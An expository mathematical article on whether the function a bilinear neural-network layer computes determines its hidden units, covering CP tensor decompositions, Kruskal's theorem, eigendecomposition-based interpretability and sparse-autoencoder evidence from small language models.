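# Uniqueness of rank decompositions for the tensor a bilinear layer computes

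## What a bilinear layer computes and what it means to identify its hidden units

A bilinear layer is a component of a neural network that multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its inputs. It takes a vector x of n numbers, forms two linear projections Wx and Vx with r entries each, multiplies the two entry by entry, and mixes the r products linearly into m outputs:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The symbol ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product. Each of the r products is a hidden unit. Unit a has two input vectors, w_a and v_a (row a of W and row a of V), and one output vector, p_a (column a of P). It computes the number (w_a·x)(v_a·x) and adds p_a times that number to the output. So the layer computes m quadratic polynomials in the n inputs.

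Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, would like to treat the hidden units as the working parts of such a layer. That is only safe if the function the layer computes determines those units. If a second layer with quite different units gives the same y for every x, no experiment on inputs and outputs favours one set of units over the other, and an explanation based on one set partly describes how training happened to represent the function. Whether a second layer exists is a question about tensors (arrays of numbers with three or more indices). Mathematicians have studied this question for decades as the uniqueness of rank decompositions.

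### Where the layer comes from

In 2016 Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, which has the same form except that one of the two projections first passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. That projection then gates the other. They also suggested leaving out the sigmoid, called the result bilinear, and credited it to a 2007 language model by Mnih and Hinton.

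Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested the variants in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. After 524,288 training steps, the bilinear version had a log-perplexity of 1.648 on held-out text (lower is better). The ordinary layer with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, had 1.677, and SwiGLU, a gated unit with a smooth nonlinearity, had 1.636. Gated and bilinear layers have three weight matrices instead of the ordinary two, so Shazeer reduced their hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter counts equal. All the layers had 768 inputs.

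Sharkey (2023) argued for using the layer because it is easier to understand, pointing out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that a third-order tensor and linear operations describe it completely. No such description exists for a layer with a ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) then analysed trained bilinear layers from their weights alone in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

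Few deployed language models contain a bilinear layer. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated units with a nonlinearity remain the default, so anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train it from scratch. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) gives preliminary evidence that fine-tuning on little data can turn an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one, so training from scratch may not be necessary.

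### A layer small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, with these weights:

| Unit | w_a | v_a | p_a | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (x₁ + x₂)x₁ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | x₂(x₁ + 2x₂) |

For x = (1, 2) the first unit gives 3 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 2 × 5 = 10. The output is 3(1, 0) + 10(1, 1) = (13, 10). Multiplying out for a general x gives

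y₁ = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

y₂ = x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

The outer product, written ⊗, turns the weights into a tensor. The outer product of two vectors, w ⊗ v, is the matrix whose entry at position (i, j) is w_i v_j. For unit 1, w₁ ⊗ v₁ is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). The outer product of three vectors, p ⊗ w ⊗ v, is the three-dimensional array whose entry at position (i, j, k) is p_i w_j v_k.

The weight tensor of a layer is the sum of p_a ⊗ w_a ⊗ v_a over its hidden units. Its first index picks the output and the other two pick inputs, so it consists of one n × n matrix, or slice, per output. In the small layer the slices are:

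```
for y1:   1  0        for y2:   0  0
          2  2                  1  2
```

Output i is the sum of T_ijk x_j x_k over all j and k, or xᵀT_i x in matrix notation. The slice for y₁ gives x₁² + 2x₂x₁ + 2x₂², as it should.

Biases need no separate treatment because, as Pearce and colleagues note, appending a constant 1 to x turns a bias into one more column of W or V and increases n by one.

### What the outputs determine

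The slice for y₁ has a 2 below the diagonal and a 0 above it. A 1 in each position would give the same y₁, because x₂x₁ = x₁x₂. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (M − Mᵀ)/2, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. With the same x on both sides, xᵀAx is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, and must be zero. For the y₁ slice, A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and contributes −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0.

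What remains is the function tensor, the weight tensor averaged over swapping its two input indices:

```
for y1:   1  1        for y2:   0    1/2
          1  2                  1/2  2
```

Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, put it that the order of the input slots "is not observable".

The layer's outputs determine its symmetric slices exactly. Let f be one output as a function of x, and let S be its symmetric slice. Then S_jk = ½[f(e_j + e_k) − f(e_j) − f(e_k)], where e_j is the input with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. In the small layer, y₁ is 5 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), so the off-diagonal entry is ½(5 − 1 − 2) = 1. The diagonal entries are f(e_j), so n(n + 1)/2 well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the whole function tensor. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses polarisation, the general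 form of the formula above, to decide when two networks built from such layers are equivalent. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their function tensors are equal.

Some changes to the weights never alter the function, and nobody could hope to rule them out:

- reordering the hidden units;
- rescaling the vectors within a unit by factors whose product is 1, such as doubling w_a and halving v_a;
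- swapping w_a with v_a.

These are the trivial changes. Reordering and rescaling preserve the weight tensor as well as the outputs. A swap also preserves the outputs but generally changes the tensor. For example, exchanging w₁ and v₁ in the small layer turns the y₁ slice into the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

The hidden units of a layer are identified if every layer that computes the same function with the same number of hidden units differs from it only by trivial changes. Without the condition on the number of units, no layer would meet this definition, since we can always split a unit in two by writing p_a as a sum.

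### Rank, CP decomposition and k-rank

A rank-one tensor is an outer product of nonzero vectors, and the rank of a nonzero tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. The small layer's weight tensor has rank two. It is a sum of two outer products by construction, and it cannot equal a single outer product p ⊗ w ⊗ v, because every output slice of p ⊗ w ⊗ v is a multiple of the rank-one matrix w ⊗ v, while the weight tensor's y₁ slice has determinant 2 and therefore rank two.

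A sum of outer products with the fewest possible terms is called a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. Older papers call it CANDECOMP or PARAFAC, and the standard survey, *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009), uses those names. A layer's weights always express its weight tensor as a sum of r terms, but r can exceed the rank. For example, if two units have the same w and v, then p₁ ⊗ w ⊗ v + p₂ ⊗ w ⊗ v equals (p₁ + p₂) ⊗ w ⊗ v, so one unit could replace both.

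In the function tensor, a unit's term is averaged over swapping w and v. This gives p ⊗ ½(w ⊗ v + v ⊗ w), which has rank two unless w and v are parallel. A hidden unit therefore contributes one rank-one term to the weight tensor but usually two to the function tensor.

Uniqueness theorems also use a measure of how independent the units' vectors are. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the size of its largest set of linearly independent columns. The stricter Kruskal rank, or k-rank, is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank two, and they also have k-rank two because no two of them are parallel. Replacing the third column with (2, 0) leaves the rank at two but lowers the k-rank to one, because the first and third columns are then parallel. For a bilinear layer, the theorems use the k-ranks of three matrices, whose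 columns are the w_a, the v_a and the p_a respectively.

### Why matrices fail and tensors can succeed

A matrix is also a sum of outer products, but this decomposition is generally not unique. Suppose X = ABᵀ, where A and B have R columns each and R is the rank of X. Then (AM)(M⁻¹Bᵀ) = X for any invertible R × R matrix M. The 2 × 2 identity matrix equals (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) and also (1, 0) ⊗ (1, −1) + (1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1). If R is 1, then M is a number and the only freedom is rescaling. For higher ranks, *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) points out that uniqueness requires a strong extra condition, such as orthogonal components. Training does not force a layer's hidden units to be orthogonal.

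A third index removes most of this freedom, because all the slices must use the same vectors. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes the CP decomposition as a joint factorisation of matrices. In a layer's weight tensor, the slice for output i is Wᵀ D_i V, where D_i is the diagonal matrix holding row i of P, and W and V are the same for every output. An M that keeps the middle factor diagonal for one slice will generally not keep it diagonal for another.

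In the small layer, D₁ has diagonal (1, 1) and D₂ has diagonal (0, 1). Multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first cancels V and leaves Wᵀ D₂ D₁⁻¹ (Wᵀ)⁻¹, which is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvectors are the columns of Wᵀ, w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1), with eigenvalues 0 and 1. Because the eigenvalues are different, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale, so the weight tensor determines the input vectors up to scale. The rest of the weights follow from them.

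The eigenvalues are the ratios of each unit's two output weights. If p₁ and p₂ were parallel, these ratios would be equal and the argument would fail. More generally, a CP decomposition with two or more terms can be unique only if all three k-ranks are at least two, which Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) list among the known necessary conditions in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors*. For example, if two units have the same w, their joint contribution is the outer product of w and the matrix p₁ ⊗ v₁ + p₂ ⊗ v₂, which factorises in infinitely many ways. The function has the same ambiguity, because the two units together compute w·x times a linear map of x.

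### Uniqueness for given weights and for almost all weights

Uniqueness theorems come in two kinds, and the difference matters in practice for a trained network. A deterministic theorem gives a condition to check on particular matrices. Kruskal's theorem, the best known, requires their k-ranks to be large enough. This can be infeasible to check. Confirming from the definition that 2,048 vectors in 768 dimensions have k-rank 768 would require testing every set of 768 of them for linear independence.

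A generic theorem makes the check unnecessary for almost all weights. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic Uniqueness Conditions for the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition and INDSCAL*, call the decomposition of tensors of a given size and rank generically unique if it fails to be unique only on a set of weights of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then give a unique decomposition with probability one. The condition for generic uniqueness is usually an upper bound on the number of terms that depends only on the tensor's dimensions, so checking it for a layer requires only n, m and r. In the small layer, w₁ and w₂ are parallel only if one determinant is exactly zero, which happens with probability zero for random weights.

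However, trained weights are not drawn at random. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can shrink an unneeded unit towards zero, and training on a highly symmetric task may produce units that repeat each other's directions. Such layers lie in or near the exceptional set. A generic theorem gives a reason to expect uniqueness at a certain width, but it cannot prove that a particular trained layer's decomposition is unique.

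"Almost all" also depends on the family of tensors. Domanov and De Lathauwer give a separate definition for tensors with symmetric slices, in which the two input vectors of every term are equal, because these tensors have measure zero among all tensors of their size. A theorem about almost all tensors of that size may therefore not apply to the symmetric ones. For networks whose units raise a single projection to a power, *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) reduces uniqueness of the weights to uniqueness of this symmetric kind of decomposition. A bilinear layer with w_a different from v_a does not have this symmetric form.

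### Does the function single out the units?

For the small layer it does not. Keep the second unit's input vectors, change its output vector to (−5, 1), and replace the first unit by one with w₁ = (1, 3), v₁ = (1, 4) and p₁ = (1, 0). Then

y₁ = (x₁ + 3x₂)(x₁ + 4x₂) − 5x₂(x₁ + 2x₂) = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

and y₂ is x₂(x₁ + 2x₂) as before. At x = (1, 2) the new units give 63 and 10, and the output is again (13, 10). No reordering, rescaling or swapping turns (1, 3) and (1, 4) into (1, 1) and (1, 0). The weight tensor had only one decomposition, and the function still allows different units.

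The layer has twelve weights, and rescaling removes two degrees of freedom per hidden unit, leaving eight. The function tensor has only six independent entries, three for each output, so it cannot determine the weights even up to rescaling.

Sharkey expected some ambiguity of this sort, writing that the choice of feature directions in a bilinear layer would always be "somewhat arbitrary" because a linear map has no preferred basis. That is true of W or V alone, but the entry-by-entry product links them, and in a larger layer this may leave only one choice. Shazeer's layer has about 4.7 million weights, while the function tensor for 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 227 million independent entries. The count that rules out uniqueness in the small layer therefore doesn't rule it out here, though a favourable count doesn't prove uniqueness either. When there are as many outputs as inputs,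 Kruskal's theorem would prove uniqueness for the weight tensor up to roughly one and a half hidden units per input, but Shazeer's layer exceeds that limit, with two and two thirds.

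## A layer with one output

When a layer has a single output, each p_a is just a number, and the layer computes one quadratic polynomial:

y = Σ p_a (w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀQx

Q is the symmetric matrix Σ ½p_a(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ), where the sum runs over the hidden units. This matrix is the only slice of the function tensor, so the outputs determine Q and nothing else about the weights.

The hidden units give one way to write Q as a sum of r terms. If r is 1, this way is unique apart from the order and scale of the two linear factors, because the quadratic polynomial Q factors uniquely. If r is 2 or more, there are infinitely many ways.

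The one-output case also comes up in layers with hundreds of outputs. For any direction u in the output space, u·y is a quadratic form in x. Its matrix Q is the sum of the output slices, each multiplied by the matching entry of u. Pearce and colleagues analyse trained layers this way, one output direction at a time.

### How much freedom the hidden units have

Take y = x₁² + x₂², computed by two hidden units with w₁ = v₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = v₂ = (0, 1). Rotating both units by any angle θ gives

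(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ)² + (−x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)² = x₁² + x₂²

because the cross terms cancel and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. With cos θ = 3/5 and sin θ = 4/5, the units compute (3x₁ + 4x₂)²/25 and (−4x₁ + 3x₂)²/25. At x = (1, 2) they give 121/25 and 4/25, which add up to 5, and the original units give 1 + 4.

With a minus sign, rotations no longer work but something similar does. For example, x₁² − x₂² equals (5x₁ + 3x₂)²/16 − (3x₁ + 5x₂)²/16. In general, suppose Q is a signed sum of k squares, with k no larger than it has to be. Put the vectors inside the squares into the rows of a matrix U, scaled so that every coefficient is +1 or −1, and put those signs on the diagonal of a matrix J. Then Q = UᵀJU. Any k × k matrix M with MᵀJM = J preserves the signed sum of squares, so replacing U with MU leaves Q unchanged:

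(MU)ᵀJ(MU) = UᵀMᵀJMU = UᵀJU

Every other way of writing Q as k signed squares arises like this, up to reordering. If all the signs are the same, the allowed M are the rotations and reflections.

Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, point out that one-output networks of squares always have this extra symmetry. The allowed matrices form a family with k(k − 1)/2 continuous parameters, which is one angle for two squares and 45 parameters for ten. Akbari and Jamshidi (2026), in *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks*, get the same number from the dimension of the set of functions the network can compute. They work over the complex numbers, where signs don't matter. For k ≤ n, the k squares have kn weights, but the set has dimension only kn − k(k − 1)/2.

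With one output, squares are the exception among powers. Arjevani and colleagues show that for cubes and higher powers, only the trivial changes preserve the function for almost all weights, provided the network is narrow enough and isn't one of a few exceptional sizes. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* gives a sufficient condition that likewise requires a power of at least three when there is one output, although two outputs can be enough to identify two square units.

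Hidden units in a bilinear layer are usually products, but a product is a difference of two squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use this to treat product units as a special case of signed sums of squares. So the freedom above carries over, and for products there is an even simpler way to see it. Scale each w_a so that p_a = 1. Then for any two units and any number c,

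(w₁·x)(v₁·x) + (w₂·x)(v₂·x) = (w₁·x)((v₁ + c w₂)·x) + (w₂·x)((v₂ − c w₁)·x)

since the two new terms cancel. Different values of c give different units, so a one-output layer with at least two nonzero hidden units is never identified. This holds for all weights, with no exceptional set to worry about.

The first output of the small layer from the previous section is an example of this exchange. Its units computed (x₁ + x₂)x₁ and x₂(x₁ + 2x₂). Setting c = 1 turns them into (x₁ + x₂)² and x₂², and the sum is still x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². An interpretation that relied on the units being products of two different factors rather than squares would be describing an arbitrary choice.

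The family of alternatives grows with the number of product units. After removing rescaling, r units have r(2n − 1) adjustable numbers. When 2r ≤ n, the matrices Q they can produce form a set of dimension r(2n − 2r + 1), which leaves 2r(r − 1) free parameters: none for one unit, 4 for two and 24 for four. Wider layers have even more free parameters, because Q never has more than n(n + 1)/2 independent entries. One of the language models below has 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, so Q for a single output direction has at most 131,328 independent entries to determine about 2.1 million adjustable numbers.

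### The eigendecomposition of Q

Pearce and colleagues get around the ambiguity by picking one decomposition according to a rule. A symmetric matrix can always be written as

Q = Σ λ_i e_i e_iᵀ

where the eigenvectors e_i have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and the eigenvalues λ_i are real numbers. The output is then Σ λ_i (e_i·x)². If the eigenvalues are all different, this decomposition is unique up to order and the sign of each e_i. For x₁² + x₂², both eigenvalues are 1 and every angle θ remains possible.

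The eigendecomposition is unique because its vectors must be orthogonal, but nothing in a bilinear layer makes the vectors of its trained units orthogonal. For the small layer's first output, the eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, with eigenvectors in the directions (1, 1.62) and (1, −0.62). None of the layer's input vectors, (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), points in either direction. The eigendecomposition correctly describes what this output computes, but it does not recover the units.

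Orthogonality also depends on the scale of the inputs. The function x₁² + 4x₂² has eigenvalues 1 and 4 and a unique eigendecomposition. Measuring x₂ in units half as large doubles its numerical value, so the same function becomes x₁² + x₂², which has no preferred directions.

The case for using eigenvectors anyway is fairly strong. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues stress that the decomposition needs only the weights, not a dataset, and is exact if one keeps all the eigenvectors. It has no cross terms, so each eigenvector's contribution to the output can be read separately. Keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q of a given rank, so a researcher knows which parts to look at first.

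The second advantage, the lack of cross terms, is not unique to the eigendecomposition. Every signed sum of squares has it, including the version of x₁² − x₂² with vectors (5, 3) and (3, 5). Because the eigenvectors are orthogonal, however, moving the input along one of them changes only that eigenvector's term.

The third also needs a qualification, because "best" refers to the entries of Q, and the approximation that best matches those entries need not have the smallest error on the outputs. Arjevani and colleagues show that for Gaussian inputs, the optimal approximation still uses eigenvectors of Q but adds a constant to the eigenvalues it keeps. The constant is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues divided by the number kept plus two. In their numerical example, Q has eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5, and the best approximation with three squares has −4.2, 2.8 and 4.8 instead of −4, 3 and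 5. Akbari and Jamshidi give an example with a larger shift. The best approximation of x₁² + x₂² + x₃² by two squares on the unit sphere has eigenvalues 5/4 and 5/4. Their formula gives it a mean squared error of 1/6, compared with 1/5 for dropping one square. Other input distributions may have no comparably simple formula, and the activations inside a language model need not be Gaussian.

Pearce and colleagues do not guarantee that an eigenvector stands for a single concept. They expect orthogonality to become a problem when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest relaxing it with dictionary learning on the tensor. In their earlier paper, they note that a feature might be split among several eigenvectors, or that an eigenvector might make sense only together with others that are active at the same time. Principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions in activations rather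 than weights, has a similar weakness. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the underlying features correlate or partly overlap in practice, and principal component analysis did worse than most baselines in recent tests of steering and concept detection.

Training might favour the eigenvectors anyway, as an argument by Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* suggests. They study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared difference between Q and a target matrix. They assume that with small initial weights the learned Q lines up with the target's singular vectors, which for a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalue magnitudes are its eigenvectors up to sign. Under this assumption, each component grows at its own rate, independently of the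 others.

This is some reason to think eigenvectors matter for how a layer learns, but it doesn't single out one set of hidden units. If we put the w_a in the columns of one matrix and the v_a in the columns of another, with the output weights absorbed, and multiply both on the right by the same orthogonal matrix, the hidden units change, but Q and every term in the equation of Nema and colleagues stay the same.

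### Evidence from language models

Using eigenvectors in a language model requires output directions worth explaining. After trying the method on image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary entry as a candidate feature. Pearce and colleagues used autoencoders that kept 30 features active at a time, and took a feature's encoder direction as u.

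They tested three transformers with bilinear layers, each at about two thirds of its depth. The smallest had 6 layers and about 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The other two had 12 and 16 layers, with 162 and 335 million parameters, and were trained on web text. For each output feature, they measured the correlation between its actual activation and the sum of λ_i (e_i·x)² over only the top one or more eigenvectors. They used only inputs on which the feature was active, because noise dominates the rest and generally lowers the correlation.

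With one eigenvector the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. That is surprisingly good for a matrix that could have hundreds of important eigenvalues, but a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to only 56% of the variance. Scatter plots suggest that the approximation is often most accurate for large activations, which are arguably the ones that matter.

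The result also depends on the autoencoder. In a separate experiment on the 16-layer model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights stayed the same, so part of the low-rank structure comes from which output directions the autoencoder finds. An autoencoder that seems nearly converged by the usual measures can therefore make the layer look much less low-rank than one trained for longer would.

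Pearce and colleagues also examined one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. It is in layer 4 of the TinyStories model and involves two output features, which they call not-good and not-bad, with almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both features respond to negations such as "not" and "never", but they push the next word towards opposite sentiments. The not-good feature behaves like an AND gate. When a negation feature occurs together with an input feature that boosts negative words, it boosts positive words instead. Neither kind of input feature has much effect alone.

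The matrix Q for not-good has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. To see how they produce an AND gate, suppose the sentiment feature has components (1, 1) along the two eigenvectors and the negation feature has (1, −1). Either feature alone gives 0.62 − 0.66 = −0.04, which is close to zero. Together they have components (2, 0) and give 0.62 × 4 = 2.48. In the real model, the two eigenvectors alone predict the not-good feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 when the feature is active.

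Two squares with opposite signs are also a product. Writing s and t for the components along the two eigenvectors,

0.62s² − 0.66t² = (0.79s + 0.81t)(0.79s − 0.81t)

up to rounding. The approximate circuit could therefore be a single hidden unit that multiplies a sentiment projection by a negation projection, and as a single product it has only one such factorisation. That may be an easier way to think about it than two eigenvectors that partly cancel. However, it doesn't follow that the trained layer contains such a unit. Its 2,048 hidden units can all contribute to Q, and the correlations test how well a few eigenvectors approximate an output, not whether they match any of those units.

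### What gets lost when each output has its own decomposition

A layer with several outputs has to compute them all from the same hidden units, so a change to the units that preserves one output can alter another. The exchange with c = 1 turned the small layer's units into (x₁ + x₂)² and x₂² without changing y₁. But y₂ consists of the second unit alone, so it would change from x₁x₂ + 2x₂² to x₂².

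The same thing happens in general. If we don't absorb the output vectors, replacing v₁ with v₁ + c w₂ and v₂ with v₂ − d w₁ adds (c p₁ − d p₂)(w₁·x)(w₂·x) to the output. With one output, p₁ and p₂ are numbers, so some c and d, not both zero, make this term vanish. With several outputs, p₁ and p₂ are vectors, and if they aren't parallel, the term vanishes only when c = d = 0. More complicated changes may still work, as they did for the small layer, but each new output can rule some out.

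Finding eigenvectors separately for each output ignores this constraint. In the small layer, y₂ has eigenvectors in the directions (1, 4.24) and (1, −0.24), neither of which is an eigenvector for y₁. This gives four squares with four different directions, which don't show that two hidden units produced both outputs. Pearce and colleagues show how to rebuild the whole tensor from such separate sets, and note that eigenvectors are orthogonal within one output direction but overlap across different ones. In their TinyStories model, which has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this could take 512 × 512 = 262,144 squares, whereas the 2,048 hidden units need at most two squares each, or 4,096 in total.

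One can also build in the sharing from the start. Dooms and colleagues train autoencoders on a language model's activations, with every feature a quadratic form. In one version, each form is a combination of a few squares from a dictionary shared by all features, and the squares need not be orthogonal. On the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, these combinations reconstructed the activations better than features with one square each. Removing the limit on squares per feature improved reconstruction further, but most features then had high rank and were presumably harder to interpret.

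## A layer with up to one and a half times as many hidden units as inputs

When a layer has several outputs, the requirement that they share hidden units can be enough to make those units unique. The classical theorems prove this for the weight tensor, which the layer's outputs do not fully determine. A real network feeds the same vector x into both W and V, but measuring the weight tensor by experiment would require feeding x into W and a separate vector z into V. Output i would then be xᵀT_i z, and choosing x = e_j and z = e_k would give the entry T_ijk.

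The theorems therefore address whether a different set of r units could have the same weight tensor, which is a narrower question than whether the function identifies the units. Here, only reordering and rescaling the units count as trivial changes.

### At most as many hidden units as inputs

Start with two outputs and r = n, where the eigenvector argument for the small two-unit layer works in general. Write p_ka for the weight from hidden unit a to output k, and D_k for the diagonal matrix with entries p_k1, …, p_kr. The slices are

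T₁ = WᵀD₁V and T₂ = WᵀD₂V

If W and V are invertible and D₁ has no zeros on its diagonal, then

T₂T₁⁻¹ = Wᵀ D₂D₁⁻¹ (Wᵀ)⁻¹

The eigenvectors are the w_a, and they are unique up to scale if the eigenvalues, the ratios p_2a/p_1a, are all different.

The rest of the weights take only a little more work. Suppose someone knows the slices of another layer with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, but not its weights:

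```
for y1:   2  1        for y2:   5  3
          3  2                  8  6
```

The matrix T₂T₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (−2, 4). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 3, and the corresponding eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, 2), are the w_a. The v_a are the eigenvectors of the transpose of T₁⁻¹T₂. The matrix T₁⁻¹T₂ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and its transpose also has eigenvalues 2 and 3, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1).

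The eigenvalues show which vectors belong together. The unit with ratio 2 has w₁ = (1, 1) and v₁ = (1, 0), and the unit with ratio 3 has w₂ = (1, 2) and v₂ = (1, 1). The output weights then come from linear equations:

T₁ = 1(w₁ ⊗ v₁) + 1(w₂ ⊗ v₂)

T₂ = 2(w₁ ⊗ v₁) + 3(w₂ ⊗ v₂)

So p₁ = (1, 2) and p₂ = (1, 3). We could choose only the order and scale of the vectors.

If p₂ had been (1, 2) as well, T₂T₁⁻¹ would have been twice the identity matrix, and every vector is an eigenvector of that.

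*Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) describes a general version of the method that also works with fewer hidden units than inputs and with more than two outputs. This version replaces T₁ and T₂ with two random combinations of all the slices, and the inverse with the pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix. The random combinations help when two units have the same ratio on outputs 1 and 2 but differ on output 3. With high probability, they make all the eigenvalues different unless two output vectors are parallel.

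The weight tensor has a unique decomposition whenever the w_a are linearly independent, the v_a are linearly independent and no two p_a are parallel. Computing the decomposition is fast, taking a number of operations proportional to mn² + r³, or roughly a billion for a layer with 768 inputs, outputs and hidden units.

When some output vectors are parallel, only the units that have them lose uniqueness. *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition* (Rhodes, 2013) shows that if the w_a are still linearly independent, and so are the v_a, the tensor determines the subspace spanned by the w_a of each parallel group, and likewise for the v_a. If two units in a layer of 500 have parallel output vectors, the other 498 are still unique, and the tensor determines the plane spanned by the two units' w_a and the plane spanned by their v_a.

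Many papers call this method Jennrich's algorithm. Koiran (2024), in *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition*, points out that the name doesn't seem historically correct. An early paper by Harshman credits Jennrich with a uniqueness theorem and an algorithm, but that algorithm doesn't use diagonalisation.

### Kruskal's theorem

With more hidden units than inputs, the w_a are linearly dependent and they can't all be eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. Kruskal proved in 1977 that the decomposition can be unique anyway. Let k_P, k_W and k_V be the k-ranks of the output vectors p_a and the input vectors w_a and v_a. If

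2r + 2 ≤ k_P + k_W + k_V

then the weight tensor has rank r, and its decomposition into r terms is unique.

The eigenvalue method covers the case where the k-ranks are 2, r and r, which satisfies Kruskal's condition with equality. Kruskal's condition also allows the input vectors to be less independent if the output vectors are more independent. Since no k-rank can exceed r, the condition requires each k-rank to be at least 2.

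Here is a layer with four inputs, four outputs and five hidden units that satisfies the condition:

y₁ = x₁x₂ + q

y₂ = x₂x₃ + q

y₃ = x₃x₄ + q

y₄ = x₄x₁ + q

where q = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄). The first four units each multiply two inputs and write to one output. The fifth computes q and writes it to all four, so its vectors are w₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1), v₅ = (1, 2, 3, 4) and p₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1). The other w_a are the four coordinate vectors, and so are the other v_a and the other p_a.

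The four coordinate vectors are independent, and replacing any one of them with w₅ keeps the set independent because w₅ has no zero entries. So any four of the five w_a are independent, and k_W = 4. By the same argument, k_V = k_P = 4. Kruskal's condition requires k_W + k_V + k_P to be at least 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. The sum is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so no other five units have this weight tensor.

For the function, however, the count that ruled out uniqueness for the small layer also weighs against uniqueness here. After removing rescaling, a layer of this shape has 5 × 10 = 50 adjustable numbers, but its function tensor has only 4 × 10 = 40 independent entries. With seven or more inputs and an equal number of outputs, the count no longer rules out uniqueness, even at the largest width that Kruskal's theorem allows.

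### Why the theorem holds

Kruskal's proof took 16 pages, and Rhodes quotes a later paper that called it "rather inaccessible". Several people have since simplified it. The version below follows *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) and is short enough to give almost in full for the five-unit layer.

The idea is to look for combinations of outputs in which some units drop out. For a direction u in the output space, the combination u·y has the matrix

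T_u = Σ (u·p_a) w_a ⊗ v_a

Unit a drops out of it if u is orthogonal to p_a. If s units remain, the rank of T_u is at most s. Sylvester's rank inequality, a standard fact about products of matrices, also gives a lower bound:

rank T_u ≥ min(s, k_W) + min(s, k_V) − s

In the five-unit layer, k_W and k_V are both 4. If two, three or four units remain, the two bounds agree and the rank equals the number of units. If all five remain, the rank is at least 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. Any four of the output vectors span the output space, so no nonzero u makes four units drop out. The rank of T_u is therefore at least two for every nonzero u, and it is two only when u is orthogonal to three of the five output vectors.

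Each of the ten ways to choose three output vectors gives one direction u, up to scale. Four of the directions are the individual outputs, since y₁, for instance, contains only units 1 and 5. The other six are differences such as y₁ − y₂ = x₁x₂ − x₂x₃, where q cancels. We can find all ten from the slices alone by searching for combinations of rank two.

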